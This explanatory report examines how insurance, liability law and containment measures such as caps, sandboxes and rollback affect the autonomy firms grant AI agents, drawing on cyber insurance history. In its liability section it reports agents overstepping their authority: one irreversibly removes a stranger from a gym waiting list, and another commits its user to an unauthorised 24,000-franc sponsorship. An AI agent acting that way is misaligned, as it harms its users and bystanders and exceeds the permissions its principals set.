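# How insurance and containment affect the autonomy firms grant AI agents

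## Who pays when an AI agent causes a loss

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with limited or no human approval of each step. Current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and connect to other software so they can place orders, edit files or move money. The firm that uses an agent is its deployer. The deployer often buys the agent from another company, the developer, which builds it on a model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

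Every deployer has to settle how much its agent may do alone. An agent that acts without approval saves more staff time, and it can also lose more money before anyone notices. Insurance bears on that choice because it changes who pays for a loss. Technical limits on the agent bear on it too, because they change how large the loss is likely to be. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cite a survey in which some 60% of business leaders admitted to slowing their adoption of AI on purpose, out of concern about errors and malfunctions. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, and the report makes the case for more such insurance.)

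An online retailer might at first let its customer-service agent only answer questions about orders and returns. Some months later, it might let the agent issue refunds of up to $200, with staff deciding larger ones, and later remove the cap. The model can stay the same while the retailer expands the agent's permissions.

### Autonomy and containment

An agent's autonomy is what it may do without a person approving it, with what access, for how long and at what stakes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy more narrowly, as the extent to which designers let an agent operate without its user's involvement, leaving out the agent's tools. By that definition, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unwatched has high autonomy, while one with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user has low autonomy. For someone counting losses,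 the tools matter as much as the supervision, since an agent with no connection to the payment system cannot send money to the wrong person.

Autonomy is also distinct from capability. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from engineers at ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare agents with employees, who may be able to do a task and still need a manager's approval. They score capability and permission on separate five-level scales. Reviewers first assess what the system can do, which sets a ceiling on permission, then choose a lower level if the risk is unacceptable. At level two of the permission scale, an agent only gives advice. At level three, it acts under supervision, where a person approves the action, or the firm can reverse it or soften its effects. At level four, people set goals and limits in advance but no longer approve individual actions, which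 is roughly where the retailer's uncapped refund agent belongs. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at levels one to three.

Containment means the technical and organisational limits on what an agent can reach or do. These include sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), narrow permissions, spending caps, approval steps, monitoring, and rollback (undoing what the agent did). The Australian government's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), advises organisations to adopt agents gradually, use them for low-risk tasks, strictly control their privileges, and monitor them continuously.

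The retailer can change the agent's autonomy or its containment without changing the other. For example, it could keep the uncapped agent but hold every refund above $200 for a day and stop all payments once the day's total reaches $5,000. The agent still needs no approval for any refund, so its autonomy barely changes, but the retailer can lose at most $5,000 in a day. Or the retailer could remove the agent's refund cap without adding any containment. Approval steps are harder to separate because they both contain the agent and reduce its autonomy. A firm that replaces approvals with monitoring and rollback swaps one kind of containment for another and also raises the agent's autonomy.

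How well the swap works depends on whether the firm can undo the action. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent's changes to a software repository, which a developer can reverse, with an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process, which nobody can reverse. A refund falls between the two, because the retailer can cancel it during the one-day hold but afterwards has to ask the customer for the money back.

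### Who bears the loss

The retailer loses money if the agent refunds goods that nobody returned, and the customer does if the agent wrongly says that the return period has expired. The developer may owe compensation if its software ignored the cap, and conceivably the model provider may too if a faulty update caused the error. People with no connection to the agent can also lose. ASD (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user and, to get a place, removed another customer from the waiting list, a change it could not reverse.

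The best-known ruling on this is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt relied on this and bought two full-price tickets. The airline's bereavement page ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund, though one of its representatives conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

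Air Canada argued before the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had no reason to expect customers to check one page of its site against another. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

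Commentators give the case more weight than it deserves. Business Law Today notes that it was not a court decision. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never produced, so a better-prepared deployer might do better. People often cite the case as an example of AI "hallucination", but the airline never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. Still, the tribunal applied ordinary negligence law, and its reasoning does not depend on the technology. The chatbot also had no power to pay anyone, so the retailer's agent could create the same liability while it was still only answering questions.

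Under a California law, AB 316, people or firms sued over an AI system they built, altered or ran cannot defend themselves simply by arguing that it acted on its own (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). The statute does not settle how the deployer and developer should divide the loss. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that responsibility fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. On that principle, the company providing the agent would be responsible for actions outside the scope its customer authorised.

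Yao similarly looks at where the agent departed from what its user had authorised. In one of Yao's cases, which the *New York Times* first reported, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to find him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman had authorised the outreach but not the sponsorship, which he could not pay for. He eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

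Yao's reasoning implies, though Yao does not spell it out, that a deployer who gives an agent more autonomy can pass fewer losses up the supply chain, because fewer of the agent's actions count as departures from its instructions. If a refund agent with a $200 cap pays out $900, it has broken its instructions, and the retailer has a case against the developer. If an uncapped agent pays the same $900 to the same dishonest customer, it has done what the retailer allowed. Contracts can shift some of the cost back. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that some suppliers of generative AI already promise to indemnify their customers for certain losses. Where no such promise applies and no claim against the developer succeeds, the deployer pays.

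The firm's losses take two forms, which insurers treat differently. First-party losses are damage to the firm's own money, systems, data or reputation, such as the wrongful refunds. Liability is what the firm owes others who sue, as Moffatt did. One incident can produce both. If an agent refunds a fraudster and also sends them another customer's card details, the retailer loses the refund and may face a claim.

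### How insurance works

The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, defines insurance as a device that transfers risk from an individual to a company and reduces uncertainty by pooling. Suppose 1,000 retailers each face a 1-in-100 chance every year of a $200,000 loss from their agents. A single retailer will lose either nothing or $200,000 in a given year. An insurer covering all 1,000 expects ten losses a year, and the number will fall between seven and thirteen in roughly three years out of four. Each retailer's expected loss is $2,000 a year, so the insurer charges a premium of perhaps $3,000 to cover that loss, its expenses and a profit.

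The insurer can count on premiums to cover claims only if the losses are independent. According to Trout and colleagues, three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. If one faulty update caused the $200,000 loss at 400 of the retailers at once, the insurer would owe $80 million but would have collected only $3 million in premiums. Insurers call the risk of many losses from one cause accumulation risk.

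Insurance policies rarely cover a whole loss. The deductible is what the policyholder pays first, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. With a $25,000 deductible and a $500,000 limit, a $200,000 loss costs the policyholder $25,000 and the insurer $175,000, while a $1 million loss costs each of them $500,000. An exclusion removes a type of loss from coverage. Insurers often add exclusions through an endorsement, which is an amendment that overrides the main contract.

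Several businesses are involved in insuring the retailer. The carrier is the insurance company that issues the policy and is responsible for paying claims. A broker finds coverage for the customer but earns its commission from the carrier. A managing general agent is a specialist firm that a carrier authorizes to assess applicants, set terms and issue policies in the carrier's name. These firms are common in new lines of insurance, including AI, where carriers lack expertise. Reinsurers insure the carriers, so they influence which risks carriers can afford to take.

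Standard business insurance policies were not developed for AI agents, but four of them might cover a loss that an agent causes. The descriptions below follow the glossaries of the NAIC and of Trout and colleagues, and the refund examples are illustrations.

| Policy | What it covers | A loss it might reach |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Claims for bodily injury, property damage, and personal injury such as libel | The agent falsely tells others that a customer is a fraudster |
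| Professional liability (errors and omissions) | Claims over mistakes or negligence in professional services | The retailer sues the developer because the agent ignored its cap |
| Cyber | Costs of data breaches, ransomware and network outages | The agent sends one customer's details to another |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims against managers over how they ran the company | Shareholders sue over the decision to drop the cap |

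The table leaves out the simplest loss, in which an uncapped agent gives money away. Cyber insurance may not cover this. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that most cyber policies require a specific security event, such as unauthorised access, whereas an agent can cause a loss using access that the firm gave it on purpose. If a policy neither mentions nor excludes a risk, any cover it provides is called silent cover, and Trout and colleagues estimate that this made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but that is less certain now that insurers are writing AI exclusions. The alternative to silent cover is affirmative cover, which names the risk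 and prices it.

### Adverse selection, moral hazard and risk compensation

Insurers know less about an applicant's agents than the applicant does. If careful retailers lose $1,000 a year on average and careless ones $5,000, and the insurer cannot tell them apart, it might charge everyone $3,000. Careful retailers find this too expensive and leave. Those who remain cost $5,000 each, so the insurer has to raise the premium. This is called adverse selection, and it is one reason insurers underwrite, which means assessing applicants to decide whether to cover them, on what terms and at what price.

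Adverse selection concerns who buys insurance. Moral hazard means taking less care, or more risk, once insured because someone else will pay part of the loss. Risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, means taking more risk because a safety measure has made the activity less dangerous. To an outside observer, it can look identical to moral hazard.

With the $200 cap in force, the retailer spends $40,000 a year on staff who review larger refunds and catch nearly all the false claims. If the agent decided those refunds alone, the retailer would save the $40,000 but lose about $60,000 to false claims, so it keeps the cap. If an insurer agrees to pay half of such losses, for a premium that does not depend on the cap, the retailer's share falls to about $30,000 and it gains about $10,000 a year by dropping the cap. This is moral hazard, because insurance gives the retailer a reason to drop a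 safeguard that costs less than the losses it prevents.

Suppose instead that the retailer has no insurance but installs a fraud checker that halves the false claims, to $30,000. Ignoring the checker's price, dropping the cap again gains the retailer $10,000, this time at no one else's expense. This is risk compensation, because false claims still rise from almost nothing to $30,000 even though the checker makes the agent safer than it would otherwise be.

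So risk compensation isn't always a mistake. It goes wrong when the extra losses fall on other people, like the gym customer on the waiting list, or when the firm overestimates how well its containment works. If the checker stops only a quarter of the false claims, the retailer loses $45,000 to save $40,000.

Economists distinguish how carefully someone does something (the level of care) from how much of it they do (the level of activity). Containment mostly concerns the level of care, while autonomy mostly concerns the level of activity. Moral hazard can affect both, since an insured retailer might drop the cap and stop paying for the fraud checker.

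Insurers can push back with a larger deductible, which leaves more of each loss with the retailer. An insurer that noticed the missing cap could add $30,000 to the premium, and the retailer would then do better to restore the cap. Or the insurer could refuse to cover anyone without a fraud checker. But the checker is also what made it worthwhile to drop the cap, so requiring better containment may lead to a more autonomous agent. Do insurers in practice govern how firms deploy agents, through required controls, prices and exclusions? And does better containment lead firms to give their agents work risky enough to offset the added safety?

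## How insurers can change what policyholders do, and whether they succeed

Once an insurer has collected a premium, it saves money on every loss its policyholder avoids, so it has a reason to make policyholders safer. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that in some fields insurers can regulate safety better than government agencies or courts do, because insurers know more about risk and lose money when they misjudge it. Competition adds to this incentive, since an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it and charge less than its rivals. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the main case against this view in 2022, arguing that insurers mostly offset the harm that moral hazard causes.

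### The insurer's tools

An insurer's simplest tool is to refuse to sell. This works only if the insurer can recognise a bad applicant and the applicant needs insurance. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, points out that most Americans cannot buy a home without insuring it, because they need a mortgage and lenders require cover. Retailers can run AI refund agents without insurance, so a retailer that is refused can try another insurer or go without. Even where refusals matter, they can be rare. ALAS, a mutual insurer owned by the US law firms it covers, declined to renew 20 firms in about two decades, according to Baker and Swedloff (2013) in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*.

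An insurer can also refuse to cover one type of loss. Baker and Swedloff call the result "deregulation by exclusion" and illustrate it with guns. American home insurance excludes injuries that the policyholder intended, and often any injury from a crime, so insurers rarely pay for gun violence and do almost nothing to prevent it. They ask applicants about guns only to find out whether a valuable one needs extra cover against theft. An insurer that excludes AI losses has just as little reason to care whether a refund agent has a cap on refunds.

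Instead of refusing cover, an insurer can make it conditional on certain precautions. It then has to know which precautions work and whether the applicant has taken them. In a Cato Institute summary of their article, Ben-Shahar and Logue describe environmental insurers that hold policyholders to private codes stricter than the law. Such conditions are useful where the law demands only reasonable care, because they spell out what that means in practice. But they can also help a firm avoid lawsuits without making anyone safer. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the example of insurers that covered employers against discrimination claims. They mostly coached employers on how not to get sued, and did much less to improve the workplace.

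Risk-based premiums let policyholders choose whether to reduce their risk. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare these premiums to a tax on risk. Firms that can cut their risk cheaply will do so to get the discount, and the rest will pay the higher premium. Premiums can affect how much policyholders do something as well as how carefully they do it. Car insurers charge more to people who drive more miles, and high prices keep some unsafe drivers off the road.

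To set such premiums, the insurer has to know how risky each policyholder is, but claims are often too rare to show this. A retailer with a 1% chance of a large claim each year has a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and a retailer that is twice as risky still has an 82% chance. Insurers of individual doctors generally set premiums by specialty and location and ignore the doctor's own record, Baker and Swedloff report, and ALAS charges a flat rate per lawyer. Premiums that follow a firm's record do seem to have improved safety in workers' compensation, which covers injuries at work. The effect is clearest at larger firms, which have enough injuries for the record to show how risky they are.

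Deductibles require no information about the policyholder. They give a retailer a reason to prevent small incidents, but much less reason to care whether a large one costs $100,000 or $400,000. Abraham and Schwarcz say that deductibles are not a form of regulation, because they are simply losses the insurer does not cover. Trout partly agrees, but thinks even a small deductible can change behaviour a good deal.

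Insurers can also inspect and monitor policyholders. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells liability cover to US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and uses the results in setting premiums. Some car insurers offer discounts to drivers who let them record how they drive. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, whose study Trout cites, found that safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and that those who did became 30% safer.

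Inspection costs too much for small policies. Insurers told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than the rest. Some policyholders do not want that attention. Baker and Swedloff recount how an insurer of company directors sent a customer detailed advice on avoiding lawsuits. The customer returned the advice because it did not want it in its files, where shareholders' lawyers could presumably have found it. Insurers also have reason to limit their safety services, because courts can hold them liable when those services go wrong.

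After a loss, the insurer can refuse to pay a policyholder that broke the policy's terms or misstated something important in its application. Ben-Shahar and Logue, in their Cato Institute summary, defend checking applications only when someone makes a claim because it keeps applicants honest at little cost, though they accept that an insurer could abuse the practice by asking vague questions. Checking applications this way works less well for a risk that changes during the policy. If the retailer truthfully writes in January that its agent has a $200 cap and removes the cap in March, its application contained no misstatement. The insurer would need a term requiring the retailer to keep the cap, and it would probably learn of the breach only after a loss.

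Insurers can also pay for safety research and lobby for safety laws. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes the ratings, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. A single insurer has less reason to do this, because rivals that didn't pay for the research can offer the same safer policyholders a lower price. Car insurers avoided this problem by sharing the cost, an arrangement Trout describes as the exception.

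Insurers' lobbying doesn't always promote safety. Baker and Swedloff write that malpractice insurers have mostly lobbied to limit patients' lawsuits, and suggest that this is because few injured patients make a claim, so preventing injuries saves insurers little money. Avraham and Porat (2023) argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers can profit from higher risk, because it increases demand for insurance, and may even lobby against safer technology.

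### Whether insurers reduce harm overall

These tools count as regulation only if they do more than offset moral hazard. Suppose a group of uninsured firms causes $100 million of harm a year. They buy insurance, become less careful, and would now cause $120 million. If the insurers' requirements prevent $30 million of this, harm falls to $90 million, and Trout calls the $10 million improvement a net regulatory effect. If the requirements prevent only $15 million, harm is $105 million, which is worse than if nobody had bought insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz think insurers rarely reduce harm below what it would be without insurance, and that preventing some of the increase caused by insurance is only damage control.

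Ben-Shahar and Logue's best examples are crash tests, fire codes and workers' compensation. These show that insurers do useful things, but not that people are safer than they would be without insurance. Whether insurance makes people safer is disputed even for cars. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, in a study Trout cites, found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful, enough to increase traffic deaths.

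The critics' best example is insurance for company directors. Baker and Swedloff report that these insurers do not make cover conditional on precautions, offer no discounts for them, and give little advice. They attribute this to executives buying the policy with shareholders' money and not wanting an insurer to interfere with how they run the company. Firms that deploy agents could have the same problem if the managers who gain from automation also choose the insurance.

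In Trout's reading of the research, insurance for frequent, minor pollution has at best helped slightly and has sometimes made firms more careless. Insurance for severe pollution accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm.

### When insurers have room to help

Trout's explanation begins with a firm that has no insurance, would pay for all the harm it causes and judges its risks correctly. Such a firm already takes the right amount of care, so an insurer cannot improve on that. Insurers can reduce harm only where something has distorted a firm's incentives.

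One such distortion is that the firm may be judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. For example, a start-up with $1 million in assets might run an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss to others. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the start-up can lose at most $1 million, so its own expected loss is only $10,000. A control that costs $30,000 and halves the risk would prevent $50,000 of expected harm but save the start-up only $5,000, so the start-up would not buy it.

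An insurer covering the full $10 million would have to charge at least $100,000, or $50,000 if the start-up installed the control. Installing it would cost the start-up $30,000 and save $50,000 in premiums. But few start-ups would choose to pay $50,000 a year to insure against an expected loss of $10,000, so the lower premium would lead them to install the control only if the law or a customer required them to have insurance.

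Competition can also leave firms too careless. Safety research is expensive and rivals can copy the results, so each firm does too little of it. An insurer that covers several rivals can pay for the research once, and it has no stake in which of them wins. Managers may also neglect rare disasters because they expect to have changed jobs before one happens. Insurance premiums make the firm pay for that risk every year.

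Trout expects insurers to achieve least where the victims are the firm's own customers, because customers who hear about accidents can go elsewhere. The retailer is in roughly this position. It loses money if its agent pays false claims, and customers if the agent refuses valid ones. These losses already give it good reasons to be careful, so insurance might do little except weaken those reasons. Insurers have more room to help with agents that can harm outsiders, such as the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym waiting list.

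Insurers don't always do as much as they could to change what policyholders do. According to Trout, how much they do depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the insurance market. Large firms get more help than small ones because inspecting them is worth the cost. Insurers also work harder to reduce risks that could ruin them. With a new risk of moderate size, they tend to sell limited cover and learn about the risk from claims. This only works if the claims arrive soon enough. Workers who breathed asbestos in the 1950s brought claims decades later, too late for premiums to influence their employers.

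Mutual insurers tend to prevent losses better than investor-owned ones, since their policyholders keep the savings. Even Abraham and Schwarcz agree that specialist insurers can be effective. An insurer with few competitors has more reason to invest in prevention, because it is less likely to lose a safer policyholder to a cheaper rival. But courts often judge negligence by comparing a firm with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer that the industry's safety standards stay low.

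Most of this concerns the level of care. Trout argues that care is usually harder for an insurer to observe than activity, so an insurer that can improve care can often correct activity too. That is plausible for driving, where the odometer records how far someone drives. An agent's autonomy is harder to observe, because a manager can raise it at any time by changing a setting.

Suppose false claims cost the retailer $2 for every refund the agent decides alone, and the insurer requires a fraud checker that cuts this to $1. At 10,000 refunds a year, losses fall from $20,000 to $10,000. If the retailer then lets the agent decide 30,000 refunds a year, losses rise to $30,000, even though the retailer has met every condition in its policy.

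### Electricity, anaesthesia and nuclear power

Supporters of AI insurance often cite cases in which insurers helped make a dangerous technology safer. The oldest is electricity, where Trout and colleagues recount that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards, mainly fire. William Henry Merrill, the engineer behind it, had come to Chicago to inspect electrical installations at the 1893 World's Fair. The laboratory tested products and published lists of those that passed, so every insurer, manufacturer and city inspector could rely on a single test.

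Insurers clearly deserve credit for the laboratory, but its effect on fires is harder to measure. Manufacturers were improving their equipment anyway, and cities were writing wiring rules into law, though insurers helped draft some of them. Electricity use also spread so quickly that the total number of electrical fires is a poor measure of whether individual appliances had become safer.

The numbers for anaesthesia are better. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists started the Closed Claims Project, in which doctors read insurers' files on finished malpractice cases and looked for patterns. A single hospital saw too few serious anaesthetic accidents to learn much from them. By reading many insurers' files, the doctors found that patients often died or suffered brain damage because nobody had noticed in time that they were short of oxygen. Trout and colleagues credit the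 project with helping to cut deaths sharply and making insurance easier to buy. The US Institute of Medicine's 1999 report *To Err Is Human* estimated that deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from two per 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 or 300,000. Such estimates depend heavily on which deaths researchers attribute to anaesthesia, so the true fall may be smaller.

Doctors probably deserve more of the credit than insurers. The society adopted standards for monitoring patients during surgery in 1986, before the project had published its main findings on monitoring. In *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums*, published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), an insurer describes later adding the society's standards to its own policies. A board member of another insurer wrote to APSF to praise the specialty's leaders for preventing claims, which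 had lowered anaesthetists' premiums by two classes. Fingertip devices that measure blood oxygen also came into wide use in the same years.

The insurers supplied the files and some pressure. According to the Californian insurer, anaesthetists realised they would have to control their losses to remain insurable. The improvement in claims later levelled off. The Doctors Company's *Anesthesiology Closed Claims Study* puts their yearly claim rate at 3% to 6% for more than 14 years, while doctors in internal medicine caught up with them.

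In nuclear power, the policyholders themselves set up much of the system for inspecting and insuring plants. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cost about $1 billion to clean up, and the plant's owner had only $300 million of property insurance. By the end of 1980, US operators had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers plants against damage. The insurer requires its members to belong to the institute, so an operator in conflict with the institute would risk its insurance as well as its reputation.

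The operators had an unusual reason to supervise each other, because another serious accident at one plant might have led the government to close the rest. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. US reactors produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, partly because they broke down less often. But output is only a rough indicator of safety, and the federal regulator had also tightened its rules after the accident. Operators would have wanted fewer breakdowns anyway, since an idle reactor is very expensive.

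American Nuclear Insurers is the clearest case of an insurer doing the work itself. It inspects plants and sets premiums for each one. But it has advantages that few insurers have. Trout notes that it covers only the nuclear industry and has a monopoly on some of the insurance that operators must buy by law.

### What AI deployers share with these cases

Underwriters Laboratories is probably the most useful precedent for AI agents. Because most agents run on models from a few providers, one good test of a model or a popular agent product could inform thousands of insurance policies. Trout and colleagues recommend agent standards similar to the laboratory's and suggest that insurers use agents' test scores in place of the claims data they lack.

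The comparison has limits, though. A lamp that passed the test in 1900 was the same lamp a year later, but the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues, so a test result goes out of date quickly. An agent's risk also depends on the permissions each deployer gives it, which a test of the product alone can't measure.

Insurers could copy the Closed Claims Project by pooling their files on agent failures, which Trout and colleagues also recommend. They would find less repetition than the project did, because anaesthetists do similar things to similar patients, whereas one agent might refund the wrong customer and another delete a database. The files would also omit many losses, because a firm that absorbs a loss itself makes no claim. Insurers may also misjudge how well deployers manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues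 cite a survey in which nearly half the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed it adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

Firms that deploy AI agents have the least in common with nuclear operators. There are far too many of them to supervise each other, and a retailer has little to fear when another retailer's agent issues bad refunds. Most will also buy policies too small to justify an inspection by an engineer. The developers of the most powerful models are fewer and more exposed to each other's accidents, and Trout proposes compulsory insurance for them.

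In all three precedents, people became more careful but did not do less. Americans used far more electricity, surgeons operated on more patients, and reactors ran for more of the year. This was mostly good, since the activity was valuable and the risk per use had probably fallen a lot. But the precedents offer little evidence that insurers can limit activity. Unless the premium rises with an agent's authority, as a car premium rises with mileage, an insurer gives a deployer little reason to limit what the agent does.

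## What cyber insurance did to security practice

Cyber insurance is the closest test so far of whether insurers can change how firms run a risky technology. Like insurance for AI agents, it covers fast-changing software, and most policyholders depend on the same few suppliers. It is also more than twenty years old and has been through a boom, a crisis and a recovery.

Much of the early demand for cyber insurance came from a 2002 California law, the first in the US to make companies tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Customers who learned of thefts began to sue, and insurers began to sell cover for the cost. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which the average breached firm spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying customers. Insurers later extended their policies to ransomware, in which criminals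 lock a firm's files and demand money to unlock them.

The US government hoped that cyber insurers would improve security as well as pay for breaches. In theory, insurers would see from their claims which precautions worked, reward firms that took them, and revise their demands at each annual renewal. Regulators, by contrast, could take many years to write a single rule. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security convened experts in Washington to ask why the market was growing so slowly. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, the market did grow but did little to make policyholders more secure.

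### Why questionnaires changed little

Insurers assessed most applicants with a long questionnaire. It asked whether the firm encrypted its data, updated its software regularly, had a plan for responding to attacks, and used multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. A firm could truthfully answer yes and still be exposed. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of a company that uses MFA but forgets to turn it on for some old accounts, any one of which could let an attacker in.

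Even accurate answers would have had little effect on the price, because most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry. In 2019 Sasha Romanosky and colleagues published a study of the cyber policies that insurers had filed with US state regulators. The simplest policies charged every buyer a flat rate, and some insurers had based their prices partly on what competitors charged. If a retailer's premium is $20,000 a year whether or not it spends $30,000 on better security, the spending saves it only the losses its policy doesn't cover.

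Insurers also didn't know which precautions to reward. The law rarely required firms to report attacks other than thefts of personal data, and attackers changed their methods as defences improved. Insurers' own claims files were a poor guide too. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that insurers usually supply a lawyer to oversee the investigation of an attack. Some of these lawyers don't want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, because people suing the policyholder could use the record in court. An insurer could pay for an investigation and still not learn whether MFA would have stopped the attack.

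Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, defends insurers against most of Schwarcz and Wolff's criticisms but accepts this one. Trout adds that the lawyers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the attacked firm. The anaesthetists who read insurers' malpractice files in the 1980s had much better evidence.

### How price competition weakened requirements

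Insurance markets alternate between soft and hard. In a soft market, insurers have plenty of capital and compete for customers, so prices fall and terms become more generous. After heavy losses the market hardens, and insurers raise prices, lower coverage limits and turn applicants away.

An insurer has little power to demand precautions in a soft market. Suppose MFA would cost a retailer $15,000 to install, and its broker asks ten insurers for quotes. If only one requires MFA, the retailer buys from another, and the strict insurer loses a customer without making anyone safer. Schwarcz and Wolff report that brokers and clients also pressed insurers to keep their assessments light, and that many insurers kept using questionnaires to avoid upsetting customers.

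Cyber insurance was very profitable in the late 2010s, which attracted competitors. Insurers usually aim for a loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) of 40% to 60%, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. The ratio for US cyber insurance was 32.4% in 2017. Then ransomware attacks became more frequent and far more expensive. By US regulators' figures, the loss ratio rose from about 45% in 2019 to about 67% in 2020 and stayed close to that in 2021. At 67%, an insurer has little left after paying commissions and running costs.

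Schwarcz and Wolff write that insurers responded by doubling or tripling many policyholders' premiums. The broker Marsh found that US cyber prices were 130% higher in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. Many insurers also lowered their coverage limits or paid only part of any ransomware loss.

People disagree about why insurers were unprepared. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected connections, and treats the losses as a failure to foresee the pandemic rather than a failure to price cyber risk. But ransomware was getting worse before offices closed. Coveware, a company that negotiates with attackers, reported that the average ransom payment rose from about $13,000 in early 2019 to about $84,000 at the end of that year. In their later report, Trout and colleagues offer a compatible explanation that puts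 some of the blame on insurers. They argue that competition in the soft market had stopped underwriters from insisting on good security, and that earlier demands for MFA might have reduced the surge.

### Required controls and how insurers check them

The hard market gave insurers the power they had lacked. When nearly all of them wanted MFA, a retailer without it could no longer turn to a less strict insurer. Insurers also began to expect offline backups, which attackers cannot lock, and endpoint detection, software that watches each computer for suspicious activity. Trout cites their agreement on MFA and endpoint detection as proof that insurers can find precautions that stay useful as attacks change.

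Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. That seems too generous. Most insurers made it a firm condition of coverage only after the ransomware losses, and others were pushing for it at the same time. In 2021, Google enrolled millions of users automatically and a presidential order told US federal agencies to adopt it. Insurers probably made the most difference at medium-sized firms, which had no regulator forcing them to act and no security department to argue for the expense.

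How widely a firm uses MFA matters as much as whether it uses MFA at all. In 2023 Marsh compared its clients' questionnaire answers with their later claims. It found that firms using MFA for all remote and administrator access and all sensitive data were 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, while partial use did little to reduce attacks. A yes-or-no question about MFA cannot distinguish full use from partial use.

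A firm that attests to a security control it lacks can lose its insurance cover. In 2022, International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for a cyber policy, and its chief executive signed a statement that the company required MFA for remote and administrator access. Ransomware hit the company that May, weeks after the policy began. Travelers investigated and concluded that MFA protected only the firewall, not the servers or other systems. It sued in federal court to rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. No judge ruled on the dispute because the company agreed to the rescission in August, which left it without cover for the attack.

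The case probably made other firms answer more carefully. But Travelers had relied on a signed statement and checked it only after the attack, so its requirement had not protected anyone.

Newer insurers such as Coalition and At-Bay built their businesses on checking customers' security before a loss. Their software scans an applicant's systems from outside, as an attacker would, for outdated programs, exposed login pages and computers that anyone on the internet can reach. Such scans can predict claims. In its 2024 claims report, Coalition found that policyholders with a certain type of Cisco security device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim as those without one. Insurers can repeat the scan throughout the policy and warn customers of new weaknesses.

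This speed has become more important. The average time between the discovery of a flaw and its use by attackers fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike reported in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). A form that a firm fills in once a year does not help against a flaw that attackers exploit the same day.

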